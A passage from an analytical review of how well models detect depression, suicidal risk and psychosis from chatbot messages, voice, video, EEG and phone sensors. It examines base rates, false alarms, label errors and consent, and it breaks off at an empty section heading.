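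The bigger assumption is that the model would score other people's text in the same way. Most people in a general population have few symptoms, and the model hardly ever gave an estimate that low. Their messages would also be about work, travel plans and cooking, and a model trained only on conversations with a therapy chatbot might give them any score. Even a correct flag would indicate a high questionnaire score, not a diagnosis.

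A service could raise the cut-off, as Tieleman and colleagues suggest. If the estimates for each group followed a normal distribution with the same spread, an AUC of 0.88 would allow a specificity of 0.95 at a sensitivity of about 0.51. Among the same 1,000 people, the model would then flag 51 of the 100 with depression and 45 of the 900 without it. Just over half of its flags would be correct, but it would miss about half the cases. These figures also depend on the model ranking strangers as well as it ranks Ash users.

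### Transcripts that contradict the questionnaire

Some of the model's apparent errors may be due to incorrect labels. To estimate how many, Tieleman and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the transcripts of 750 users from the training set, along with each user's answers to the PHQ-9. Claude had to look for evidence for and against each user's score and decide whether the conversation supported it, contradicted it or was inconclusive.

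The audit found a contradiction in 10.1% of cases. The rate was 33.3% for people with minimal symptoms and 20.6% for people with mild symptoms, compared with under 3% in the next two bands and 7.5% in the severe band. The audited group had about twice the full sample's share of low scorers, so the rate across all users would be closer to 8%. In another sign of carelessness, 13 of the 51 people in the minimal band answered "not at all" to every question, perhaps to reach the chatbot sooner.

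This is weak evidence about who was wrong. A model made the judgement, and no clinician interviewed any of these people. Someone may have few symptoms over two weeks and still spend an evening telling a chatbot about a divorce. A language model could easily read that as depression, and the fine-tuned model also tends to overestimate depression when it errs. The form also covers the two weeks before the first conversation, while the messages come from the week after that conversation.

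Inaccurate labels alone can't explain the model's errors on people with low scores. If a third of the 29 people with minimal scores had misreported their symptoms, about 19 would still have had accurate labels, yet the model placed only one person in that band. Diagnostic interviews with even a few dozen low scorers would help show how often the form was wrong and how often the model was.

### People who skip the form

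Everyone in the test had chosen to complete a PHQ-9, but Slingshot wants estimates for people who don't. Tieleman and colleagues say that the users who complete the form are neither a majority nor a random subset. They justify the project by arguing that people who stop answering tend to be worse off, which is good reason to expect the two groups to differ. The pseudo-labels add non-completers to the training data, but they are guesses rather than actual scores, so they can't be used to measure the model's accuracy for these people. A direct test would be to offer a random group of non-completers a payment or a phone call to fill in the form, then compare their scores with the model's estimates. Tieleman and colleagues also warn that such models can perform unevenly across groups, but they don't report accuracy by race, sex or age.

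Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. The conversations are too sensitive to publish, and the training code is proprietary.

Some people leave the form blank because they would rather not be assessed. An ethics board exempted the study from full review under a US category that doesn't require the subjects' consent. The category covers research on existing records if the researchers keep the data in a way that doesn't readily identify anyone. The exemption doesn't cover a product that attaches a depression score to a named account and acts on it.

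Tieleman and colleagues say the method's main advantage is that it places no burden on the user, but this also makes consent difficult. Someone filling in a PHQ-9 knows what it is for and can decline to answer or understate their symptoms, whereas someone who tells a chatbot about a bad night may not realise that this could raise their score. One could fairly reply that people come to Ash for help, and that a good therapist also notices without a form when a client is getting worse, although the client knows the therapist is doing this.

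A chatbot can also ask users about their symptoms directly. *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* (2025) describes one that chats for up to 20 turns, then goes through the PHQ-9 items one at a time, asks for clarification when an answer is ambiguous, and gives the user the total and an explanation. This takes users more effort than passive estimation, but they know what they are taking part in. A company could combine the two by using the passive estimate only to decide when to offer the questionnaire. A false alarm would then take a few minutes of the user's time.

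### Looking for rare emergencies

General-purpose chatbots have far more users than Ash, and the conditions that most worry their makers are much rarer than depression. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, so these shares come to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

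*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Slingshot employees, tested how accurately a language model detected suicidal thoughts or self-harm in conversations with Ash, Slingshot's chatbot. Clinicians who had not seen the model's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found either in six. The model had flagged all six, but with so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 54%. It had also flagged five of the other 594 conversations, so its specificity was 99.2%, but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct.

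The next table applies that false-alarm rate (5 in 594) to OpenAI's shares, on the generous assumption that the detector never misses a case.

| Per million screened | Ash: suicidal thoughts or self-harm | ChatGPT: suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT: psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share affected | 1.0% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Correct flags | 10,000 | 1,500 | 700 |
| False alarms | about 8,300 | about 8,400 | about 8,400 |
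| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 15% | 8% |

The number of false alarms barely changes across the three columns, because almost everyone is unaffected in each. The share of correct flags falls only because there are fewer affected people to find. The Ash depression model, with a specificity of 0.64, would do far worse at this task. At a prevalence of 0.15%, about one in 260 of its flags would be correct.

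The ChatGPT columns are probably optimistic, because the false-alarm rate is per conversation, while OpenAI counts users over a week. If errors were independent, about 8% of unaffected people who had ten conversations in that week would be falsely flagged at least once.

Rarity also makes OpenAI's estimates uncertain. Its psychosis figure is 0.07%, so its method must have wrongly counted fewer than about 7 in 10,000 unaffected users. Even at half that error rate, half of the people counted would have shown no such signs. OpenAI doesn't give the error rate, but it warns that because these cases are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the figures a great deal. Missed cases would make the estimates too low, and some are very hard to catch. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user who had set up a code of shapes and colours for suicidal thoughts, in which black meant thinking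 about suicide intensely. When the user later wrote only in the code, Slingshot's safety classifier didn't flag the messages.

Whether it is good enough for 15% of flags to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic runs a classifier on conversations with its chatbot Claude that shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide. The banner barely inconveniences a novelist, so many false alarms are acceptable. It would be much harder to defend calling an emergency contact or the police when 85% of flags are wrong.

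OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a model that now writes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier signs of risk that ChatGPT can use in later conversations for a limited time. The summaries should help with risks that only become visible over several chats, but they also mean a mistaken flag can affect later conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. OpenAI doesn't report how often a summary described a danger that wasn't there, and it gives no new prevalence estimates.

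## Words compared with voice, face and phone data

Slingshot's model estimated depression from typed messages. Researchers have also trained models on other data, such as how fast and how flatly people speak, how their faces move, and where they go, as recorded by their phones. They have compared the results with questionnaires and diagnoses, as they have with text. The published accuracies don't show which source is best, partly because "speech" can mean several different things.

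### What the model receives

A recording of someone talking contains both the words and the voice, and methods differ in how much of each reaches the model.

| Input | Words | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Yes | Almost none |
| Acoustic features, averaged over an answer | Almost none | Yes |
| Embeddings from a speech network | Partly | Yes |
| Raw audio, given to a language model that accepts sound | Yes | Yes |

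Acoustic features are measurements of the voice, such as pitch, loudness, pauses and spectrum. One standard set has 88 of them. Nobody could work out what a speaker said from their average pitch and loudness.

A speech network, such as WavLM or HuBERT, learns from many hours of recordings, mostly by predicting stretches of sound that the training procedure has hidden. To do this well it has to tell speech sounds apart, so its embeddings can carry traces of the words as well as the tone. A language model that accepts audio goes further and hears full sentences. If it flags someone who says in a flat voice that they can't get out of bed, the result doesn't show whether the sentence or the flatness was responsible. A score labelled "audio" may therefore depend largely on words. (A transcript can't hold more information than the recording it came from, but a model may still make better use of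 the transcript.)

Researchers can isolate the voice from the words by having everyone read the same passage aloud. Of the 105 speech studies Maran and colleagues examined, 38 used a reading task. Accuracy did not differ significantly between kinds of speaking task, which is some evidence that the voice carries information apart from the words. But the studies varied so much that the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

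### Two pooled accuracies of about 80%

The broadest evidence comes from two meta-analyses published in 2025, one on text and one on speech.

| Pooled result | Text (Fisher and colleagues) | Speech, best result per study (Maran and colleagues) | Speech, worst result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Specificity | not pooled | 0.83 | 0.60 |
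| Precision | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | not pooled | not pooled |
| AUC | 0.79 | not pooled | not pooled |

The 0.80 for text is comparable to the 0.81 for speech, not the 0.66, because Fisher and colleagues took the best model from each study. They did not collect the worst results, which would presumably have lowered the figure for text too.

Picking the best of several models raises the score even when none is really better. Suppose ten models are tested on 47 people, and each has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard deviation of a score on 47 people is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 47), or about 0.067. The best of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best model would score about 0.80 and the worst about 0.60. Real models tested on the same people share many of their mistakes, which narrows the spread, but some are also better than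 others. The gap between 0.66 and 0.81 is probably due to both chance and real differences between the models, and a clinic that picked a model should expect a score in between.

Some samples that Fisher and colleagues reviewed included very few depressed people. One study used emails from 4,070 patients with cancer, of whom 127 were depressed. Its model was 92.5% accurate, but always answering "not depressed" would have been right about 97% of the time. The model found 13% of the depressed patients, and its AUC was 0.54. Cases like this help explain why balanced accuracy, at 0.71, is so much lower than accuracy, though fewer studies reported it (16, compared with 43 for accuracy).

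The two reviews also draw on different people doing different things. Within the text studies, pooled accuracy ranged from 0.84 for structured clinical interviews to 0.70 for exchanges between patients and therapists. That 14-point range is much larger than the one-point difference between text and speech.

The samples also overlap, since both reviews draw heavily on the interviews with Ellie. Fisher and colleagues took 73 of their 129 results from that family of interviews, but kept only one result per dataset when they calculated the pooled figures. Maran and colleagues included 35 studies that used DAIC-WOZ and kept several results per study, so the same corpus counted many times. The two averages therefore include some of the same people but give them very different weight. In addition, 15 of the speech studies included features based on words, so part of the evidence for speech comes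 from words.

Fisher and colleagues note that a meta-analysis of resting brain scans also gave a figure of about 80%. Habits the studies share, such as small samples and reporting the best of several models, are a likelier reason for the similar results than words, voices and blood flow in the brain being equally informative about depression.

### The same recordings as text and as speech

A fairer comparison scores the same people's words and voices in the same way. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with 13 text models and 15 speech models on six depression datasets. Software transcribed the recordings, so both kinds of model worked from the same conversations. A small classifier was trained on each model's embeddings.

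The text models averaged 76.7% and the speech models 76.6%. These are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of the two groups in proportion to their size, and so reward a model for giving the commoner answer. On EATD, a Chinese dataset, 68 of the 79 test participants were not depressed. Calling everyone "not depressed" scores

(68 / 79) × (2 × 68) / (2 × 68 + 11) ≈ 0.80

Ten of the 15 speech models and three of the 13 text models got this score and a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%. Average balanced accuracy was 68.7% for text and 68.4% for speech, so the two are still nearly equal on this stricter measure, though both score lower.

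The tie disappears in the individual datasets. The next table averages the published weighted F1 scores over all the models of each kind.

| Dataset | Language | Source of the label | People or videos scored | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | English | Questionnaire | 35 | 65% | 60% |
| E-DAIC | English | Questionnaire | 56 | 73% | 72% |
| D-Vlog | English | Annotators | about 190 | 90% | 79% |
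| EATD | Chinese | Questionnaire | 79 | 82% | 81% |
| MODMA | Chinese | Clinical diagnosis | 16 | 69% | 76% |
| CMDC | Chinese | Clinical diagnosis | 18 | 80% | 92% |

Text did better on all four datasets without clinical diagnoses, and speech did better on both datasets with them. Text's 11-point lead on D-Vlog and speech's 12-point lead on CMDC almost cancel out.

Some of these scores are less reliable than they appear. Dong and colleagues list 47 test interviews for DAIC-WOZ, but their accuracies only fit a group of 35 people, 23 of them not depressed, which is the development set. Their E-DAIC accuracies also don't fit the official test set. On CMDC, seven speech models classified all 18 test participants correctly, but a perfect score on so few people is compatible with a true accuracy of little more than 80%.

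Another reason for caution is that many of the text models were trained mostly on English, which put them at a disadvantage on Chinese transcripts. The best text model on MODMA was Baichuan2, which was built for Chinese. It scored 80%, while the best speech model scored 83%. Speech networks trained on English seem to transfer to Chinese more easily than text models do, perhaps because pitch and pace matter in both languages.

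### Vlogs, where words were ahead

In *DepressionAgent* (2026), Zhu, Lu and colleagues tested Qwen3-Omni, a language model that accepts text, sound and video, on 885 YouTube video diaries from the D-Vlog dataset. They did not train it on depression labels. Separate copies of the model described the transcript, the voice and the picture. Other copies then generated arguments for and against depression, compared the evidence from the words with that from the behaviour, and produced a final answer.

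| Input | Accuracy | F1, depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 89.6% | 0.90 |
| Voice | 57.1% | 0.40 |
| Picture | 44.7% | 0 |
| Voice and picture | 63.8% | 0.55 |
| All three | 92.4% | 0.93 |
| Calling everyone depressed | 55.3% | 0.71 |

From the picture alone, the system flagged nobody. From the voice alone, it was barely more accurate than calling everyone depressed.

Voice and face may have contributed little to the gain from combining all three inputs. In its last step, the system rereads the transcript of everyone it has judged to be at low risk. Before that step, it was 89.6% accurate, the same as with the transcript alone, and rereading added 2.8 points.

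Words also had a built-in advantage because annotators decided which vlogs counted as depressed, as in many social media datasets. To test how much their system relied on open statements about depression, Zhu and colleagues deleted depression-related terms from the transcripts, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.2%. When they deleted the whole sentences containing those terms, it fell to 86.9%. The share of depressed vloggers found dropped from 94% to 83%.

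Most of the performance remained, but Zhu and colleagues left the audio unchanged, so the deleted sentences were still audible. They had told the model to describe how the person spoke, not to judge depression from the audio, but that instruction doesn't stop a model from processing the words.

The same issue may help explain why WavLM, the best speech model in the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, scored 88% on about 190 of the D-Vlog videos, while Qwen3-Omni scored 57% from the voice. WavLM's classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled vlogs, but it could also use any traces of the words in the embeddings, whereas Qwen3-Omni passed on only a description of the voice.

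### Hospital patients, where the voice was ahead

The datasets with clinical diagnoses include psychiatric patients and, for comparison, healthy volunteers. MODMA recruited patients at a hospital in Lanzhou, China, and recorded each participant answering 29 interview items. It also recorded electrical brain activity from the scalp (EEG) while participants rested for five minutes.

In *TRI-DEP*, Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni (2025) compared the three sources in the 38 people who had both kinds of recording. They kept all of a person's recordings in either the training or the test group. Some earlier studies did not make clear whether they had done this, and if the same voice is in both groups, a model can score well by recognising the speaker.

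The best speech model had a macro-F1 of 0.81, the best text model 0.78, and the best EEG model 0.45, which is no better than guessing. The difference between speech and text was far from significant. Even the difference between speech and EEG was not significant (p = 0.10), which reflects the small sample more than EEG's performance. One of the two significance tests compared results across five groups of participants. With only five pairs, its p-value can't go below 0.0625, so it could not have found a significant difference.

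The acoustic features did much worse than the speech networks. Spectral measurements alone scored 0.55, and adding pitch, energy, pauses and speech rate raised this to 0.66. The network that scored 0.81 may capture the voice in more useful detail, or it may also pick up what people said. Running it on read-aloud passages would help to separate these explanations.

*Unveiling the Landscape of Clinical Depression Assessment* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2025) introduced C-MIND, a newer dataset that gives stronger evidence for the voice itself. It contains recordings of 169 people, 86 with major depression and 83 healthy volunteers, made over more than two years at a university-affiliated hospital. Two senior psychiatrists interviewed every participant face to face, so its depression labels are better than those in most of the field.

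Participants did three kinds of short task in a quiet room. They talked for 45 seconds at a time about topics such as their favourite food or something that had made them angry. They described pictures, including a cat, a car accident and a spaceship. They also listed as many animals, fruits, cities or vegetables as they could in 40 seconds. Cameras filmed them, and a headset measured changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain.

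Chen and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on each input. The table averages the six macro-F1 scores.

| Input | Interview | Picture description | Listing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice, 88 acoustic features | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Voice, embeddings from an audio language model | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Face, measured expression, gaze and head pose | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Video, embeddings from a vision language model | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
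| Transcript, DeBERTa embeddings | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Transcript, Qwen3 embeddings | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Blood oxygen in the brain | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Voice and video beat transcripts on every task. The 88 acoustic features contain almost no information about the words spoken, so their accuracy must come from the voice itself. Simple measurements beat the network's embeddings here, the reverse of the result on MODMA, so neither result supports a general rule about which kind of feature to use.

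Speaking rate probably explains part of the result. On average, patients spoke 392 words in 172 seconds (about 2.3 words per second), while volunteers spoke 519 words in 125 seconds (about 4.2 per second). Slowed speech is a familiar sign of severe depression, and a plain transcript leaves out the timing.

The tasks also gave people little chance to say anything that might indicate depression. Someone is unlikely to mention hopelessness while naming vegetables or talking about a favourite food for 45 seconds. The vloggers, by contrast, could talk at length and often discussed depression openly. Whether words or voice work better for detecting depression may depend more on what people were asked to talk about than on depression itself.

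The voice may well have a smaller advantage in ordinary clinics. The published scores are only consistent with a test group of 34 people, so the best result, 0.94, amounts to about two mistakes. It is also the best of 126 combinations of input, task and classifier. The participants were either patients or healthy volunteers, who are easier to tell apart than the people who come to a clinic. If many of the patients were taking medication that slows people down, a classifier could partly have detected the medication. Embeddings of the whole video scored about ten points higher than measurements of the face, but they could reflect anything else visible, such as clothes.

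The transcripts may also have been harder for simple classifiers to interpret than for a capable reader. Chen and colleagues also tested seven large language models on the material and found that they had clear limitations. Telling the models what each task was meant to reveal, and how depressed and healthy people tend to respond, raised macro-F1 by up to 10%.

### Adding voice and face to a transcript

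A video recording of a conversation captures words, voice and face together, so nobody has to choose between them. A clinic would want to know how much adding voice and face improves on the transcript alone.

The largest gain comes from Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *It Hears, It Sees Too*. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, on DAIC-WOZ and added a component for facial measurements. They aligned these measurements with the audio moment by moment so the model could connect a facial expression with a tone of voice. The F1 scores are for the 35 development interviews.

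| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.56 |
| Transcript and face | 0.64 |
| Transcript and voice | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.79 |
| Calling everyone depressed | 0.51 |

Each channel seems to help, the voice more than the face, but the transcript model's score was very low to begin with. Its F1 was 0.56, while flagging everyone would have given 24/47, or 0.51, because 12 of the 35 people were depressed. Almost any extra information would have improved on 0.56. A speech model that used no transcript, a version of WavLM tuned to recognise emotions, also reached 0.72. It is therefore unclear whether the transcript added anything once the model had the audio, which contains the participant's words anyway.

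Zhao and colleagues also left Ellie's prompts in the transcript, where they can reveal the label, but removed them from the audio. Their full system, which added a step combining judgements over shorter and longer stretches of conversation, scored 0.84 on the development interviews and 0.83 on the 47 test interviews. They broke the score down by channel only for the development interviews.

Stronger text models leave less room for audio to improve results. Ali, Fouda and colleagues, in *Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* (2024), gave E-DAIC interviews to general-purpose models with no training on the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a balanced accuracy of 77.8% and an F1 of 0.77 from text and audio together. That was 3% better than with text alone and 2.3% better than with audio alone, which suggests that the transcript and the recording contained largely the same information.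 DeepSeek-R1 had a higher balanced accuracy, 79.8%, from the transcript alone, so switching to a different text model made about as much difference as adding audio.

Dong and colleagues combined their best text and speech models in eight ways, seven of which had a lower average score than the speech model, WavLM, alone. The eighth averaged 82.0%, against 81.2% for WavLM. On D-Vlog it scored 93.1%, compared with 92.6% for the best text model, a difference of one video. They suspect that a combined model tends to learn from whichever channel is easier and neglects the other. Training methods designed to prevent this improved the results on most datasets.

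Nurfidausi and colleagues combined their models more simply, by taking a weighted average of the models' estimated probabilities of depression. They searched for the best weights in steps of 0.05.

| Combination | Weights | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech alone | | 0.81 |
| EEG and speech | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Speech and text | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.84 |
| EEG, speech and text | 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 | 0.86 |

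The search gave EEG the smallest nonzero weight available. Adding EEG to speech left the score unchanged, and adding it to speech and text raised the score by 0.025, or roughly one person in a group of 38. None of the improvements was significant, and if the researchers chose the weights using the same people they scored, some improvement was guaranteed. However, scores for speech and text combined varied less across groups of participants than scores for either alone.

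Across these studies, adding a second type of data helps most when the first is weak. This could benefit a service that has only short or guarded answers. The case for recording video is weaker when people have already talked about how they feel, because the benefit may be a point or two and faces are harder to anonymise than transcripts.

### Phones and wearables

Passive sensing collects data without asking the person to do anything. A phone can log location and movement, and a watch can log steps, sleep and heart rate. The pooled accuracies look better than those for words. Fisher and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 89% for detecting depression from wearables. Maran and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 38 wearable studies in which accuracy ranged from 70% in the worst result to 93% in the best.

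Such figures can depend heavily on who is in the sample. For *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples* (2021), Müller, Chen and colleagues trained models to detect depression from people's movements, using features like those in earlier studies. The AUC was 0.82 among 57 students, but 0.57 when they applied the same procedure to 5,262 people across the United States.

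If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, we can use these AUCs to estimate what share of people with depression each model would find. If 15% of people without depression are wrongly flagged, a model with an AUC of 0.82 would find about 60% of the people with depression, and one with an AUC of 0.57 would find about 22%. Flagging 15% of people at random would find 15%. The PHQ-9 finds about 85% at the same false alarm rate.

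The small sample explains some of the drop from 0.82 to 0.57, but not all of it, because an AUC from 57 people could easily be off by 0.1. Another explanation is that students have similar routines. On a campus where most people go to the same lectures and canteens, a student who stays in one building all day stands out. In a national sample, the same pattern could come from someone who works from home, is retired, has a newborn or has a broken leg. The model cannot tell these cases apart, but one sentence from the person would usually explain why they stay in.

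One remedy is to compare each person with their own past behaviour. If a retired person who normally walks to the shops every morning stops for two weeks, that is a change, whatever other people do. Fisher and colleagues point out that identifying who is depressed is a different task from tracking one person's ups and downs, and may depend on different signals. Sensors are better suited to tracking one person, because they produce a measurement every day that can be compared with that person's usual habits.

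A language model can also interpret sensor data once software has converted it to text, such as a list of each night's sleep and each day's steps. Zhu and colleagues' system similarly turned the faces and voices in videos into written descriptions before reasoning about them. The model can then take context into account, such as a note that the person has started working nights. It can't recover anything the sensors missed, and in the vlogs the written descriptions of the visuals were no use on their own.

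Sensors can collect data from people who produce no text. Someone who has stopped replying to messages gives a language model nothing to analyse, but their phone still records that it hasn't left the flat for four days. Sensors can also collect movement and sleep data from people who don't speak, can't write or don't share a language with the clinic. They work at night, which is useful because disturbed sleep is one of the nine symptoms on the PHQ-9. Tieleman and colleagues worried that questionnaires go missing for the people who are doing worst. A watch is less prone to that problem, provided the person keeps charging and wearing it.

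For such people a weak signal may be worth having, as long as it leads to something mild, like a phone call. The location data can reveal much more than depression, including where someone worships, whom they visit and which clinics they attend.

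## Why language is informative, and why evaluations use text

Phones and watches record signals that people never put into words, yet most researchers in this field still test their models on text. They usually defend this choice by claiming both that language holds a lot of evidence about mental health and that text is convenient, because it is easy to obtain and language models process it well. Lenz and colleagues combine the two claims when they write that psychiatry's reliance on language makes language models "a natural tool" for assessing symptoms. But either claim could be true without the other. A conversation could contain many signs of illness that a transcript would lose, and text could be the easiest material to test even if it contained very little evidence.

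### What clinicians learn from talking

Lenz and colleagues compare psychiatry with radiology to argue that language is informative about mental health. A radiologist turns an image into a report that informs the diagnosis. In psychiatry, the interview takes the place of the image, and the report describes the patient's symptoms. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues add that the result of a psychiatric assessment is also language, since it consists of descriptions where other branches of medicine would have biological values.

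Clinicians report using conversation as well as rating scales to assess patients. *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* cites a survey of 542 clinicians in four countries, of whom 83% used unstructured interviews, 83% used rating scales, and only 40% used structured interviews. The median assessment took an hour.

Clinicians learn about some symptoms, such as guilt and hopelessness, almost entirely from what patients report. A person can look calm while thinking about suicide. Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) make a similar point in *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity in Patients At Risk* about the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), on which a clinician rates 24 symptoms from 1 (absent) to 7. Ratings of anxiety, guilt and depression depend on what the patient says about them, while the clinician judges other symptoms by observation.

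*Introducing ELLIPS* (Rocca, Pistilli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes content, what people talk about, from style, which includes their word choice, grammar and how they connect sentences. People probably have less control over style, so it may reveal things they did not mean to report.

Discriminant validity is a problem here too, as it was for the Twitter model. Rocca and colleagues cite a study in which models separated people with one clear diagnosis from healthy people with F1 scores of up to 0.9, but scored no higher than 0.5 when distinguishing several overlapping diagnoses. Guessing would score well below 0.5, so the models had learned something, but clinicians have to make this harder distinction.

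### Free answers and rating scales

Kjell and colleagues argue that free answers convey more information than rating scales. A scale offers a fixed set of responses, whereas language lets people express extremes, fine shades, several feelings at once and things the scale's designers did not think of. In an example from *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, someone asked whether they are satisfied with their partner might begin, "Most of my expectations are met, but...". A score out of seven would leave out whatever came after the "but".

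Kjell and colleagues asked 100 people how they were feeling, first in an open text box and then on a scale of 20 emotions, each rated from 1 to 5. The diversity index they computed was 366 for the free answers and 77 for the scale, or 4.8 times as high for the free answers.

The index seems to measure how many different responses people effectively used. Twenty items with five options allow only 100 different item ratings, so the scale could not have scored much above 77, whereas the vocabulary of an open answer has no such limit. The 4.8 is therefore a ratio of how varied the responses are, not of how much they tell a clinician about depression. A patient who mentions their dog's name also adds variety, and Kjell and colleagues acknowledge that the extra information may be irrelevant to the condition.

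A better test is whether free answers track something outside both formats. *Natural Language Response Formats* compared models' scores with self-reported sick leave and healthcare visits in 145 people held out from model building. In 9 of 12 comparisons, scores from free text correlated with these outcomes at least as strongly as rating scales did. With 145 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.16, so this is decent evidence that free text is no worse than rating scales, but weak evidence that it is better.

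Free answers can also reveal gaps in the questionnaires. The same paper cites a study that asked people which aspect of depression is hardest to live with. They most often named mental pain, which appears in neither the DSM-5 criteria nor the usual scales.

It is less clear whether open answers separate similar conditions better than rating scales do. *Precise language responses versus easy rating scales* reports that they distinguish depression from anxiety better. But in the well-being study that claimed to approach the theoretical limit, the language-based scores for harmony and satisfaction were harder to tell apart than people's own ratings.

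### When speech is itself the symptom

Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may hear voices or hold delusions, is the clearest example of why language is informative. Rocca and colleagues point out that thought disorder is a primary diagnostic criterion for schizophrenia, and clinicians infer it mainly from how patients speak, so patients don't have to report it themselves. Cecchi and Corcoran (2018), in *Automated Analysis of Recent-Onset and Prodromal Schizophrenia*, name two forms of thought disorder, derailment (drifting off the subject) and poverty of speech (saying very little).

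Incoherent speech can look orderly. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* quotes a patient who explains that tension prevents joy and then says, "Therefore, I already have conned you." The passage is full of words that normally connect ideas, such as "when", "then" and "so", but the ideas don't connect, so counting those words would not reveal the incoherence.

Researchers instead measure whether neighbouring stretches of speech are about similar things. *Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* credits Elvevåg and colleagues with first doing this using latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of today's embeddings. The software compares two passages, a and b, by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers:

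cosine = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose three sentences have the lists (4, 3), (3, 4) and (−3, 4), though real lists have many more numbers. The first two are about a dog and a cat, and their cosine is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. The third is about mortgage rates, and its cosine with the second is (−9 + 16) / 25 = 0.28. A speaker whose cosines are often low is jumping between subjects. The measure is crude, because someone who changes the subject to answer a new question also scores low, and someone who repeats themselves scores high.

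The best-known forecast comes from *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*. The researchers interviewed 34 young people whom clinicians considered at high risk of psychosis, then assessed them every three months for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis. Three features of the first interview predicted which five: semantic coherence, the length of the longest phrase, and the use of determiners such as "which". For each person, a classifier trained on the other 33 predicted the outcome correctly, which was better than classification based on clinical ratings.

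Only five of the 34 people developed psychosis, so predicting that nobody would develop it would have been right 85% of the time. Identifying all five is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 48%. Luck alone can't explain the result, because five people picked at random from the 34 would have a 1 in 278,256 chance of being the right five. But if the researchers settled on those three features after trying others on the same 34 people, testing on one held-out person at a time would not fully correct for that.

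Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, tried to reproduce the finding. They applied automated methods to transcripts that Bearden and colleagues had coded by hand in an older study, which found that illogical thinking and poverty of content preceded psychosis. *Language abnormalities in schizophrenia*, a review, reports that a later model using lower coherence, more variable coherence and fewer possessive pronouns was 79% accurate on test data. That figure is more believable than 100%, but always answering "no" would have been more accurate in the original sample.

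These forecasts have one advantage over most of the field's results because the label is a later event. A patient who hides symptoms can mislead both the interviewer and a model reading the transcript, but whether the patient later becomes ill shows whether their predictions were correct.

### Language models as raters of psychosis interviews

More recent studies ask language models to rate symptoms as a clinician would. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* used 678 partial transcripts of an interview called PSYCHS, which asks about 15 symptoms of emerging psychosis and can take more than two hours. Ratings from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had intraclass correlations with those of trained researchers of 0.74 for symptom severity and 0.75 for frequency.

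This is a mirror evaluation, and both figures pool all 15 symptoms. Some symptoms are common and others rare, so a model gets some credit just for distinguishing the two. For single symptoms, the intraclass correlation on severity ranged from 0.86 for hearing things to 0.20 for the belief that someone is secretly in love with you.

The model correctly judged whether a person met the criteria for high risk in about 80% of 556 visits. We calculate from the published scores that 349 of the visits met the criteria, so always answering "yes" would have been right 63% of the time. The model found 326 of the 349 but wrongly flagged 87 of the other 207.

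Chen and colleagues came closer to an independent test by using PSYCHS transcripts to predict ratings on a different scale, the BPRS. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an intraclass correlation of 0.73, but the version of the statistic they used estimates the reliability of two ratings averaged together. For a single rating, the figure would be about 0.57, close to the ordinary correlation of 0.58 between the model's totals and the clinicians'.

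For the median symptom, the model's rating was within one point of the clinician's 84% of the time, almost the same as the 83% in a 1993 study of human raters. This level of agreement is easy to achieve because the average symptom rating was only about 1.6 on the seven-point scale, and rating everything 2 would be within a point of any true rating from 1 to 3.

When an open conversation replaced the symptom interview, the intraclass correlation fell to 0.42. The model's average total was 28, compared with a true average of 38 and a minimum possible total of 24. It mostly treated unmentioned symptoms as absent.

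A clinic would already have a patient's previous ratings. For 153 patients with at least two visits, using the last total score as the prediction gave a typical error of 7.19 points. The model's error was larger when it read only the new transcript, but fell to 6.32 when it also had the previous transcript and its ratings. So the new conversation seems to add some information to the record, though not much.

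### Why researchers test on text

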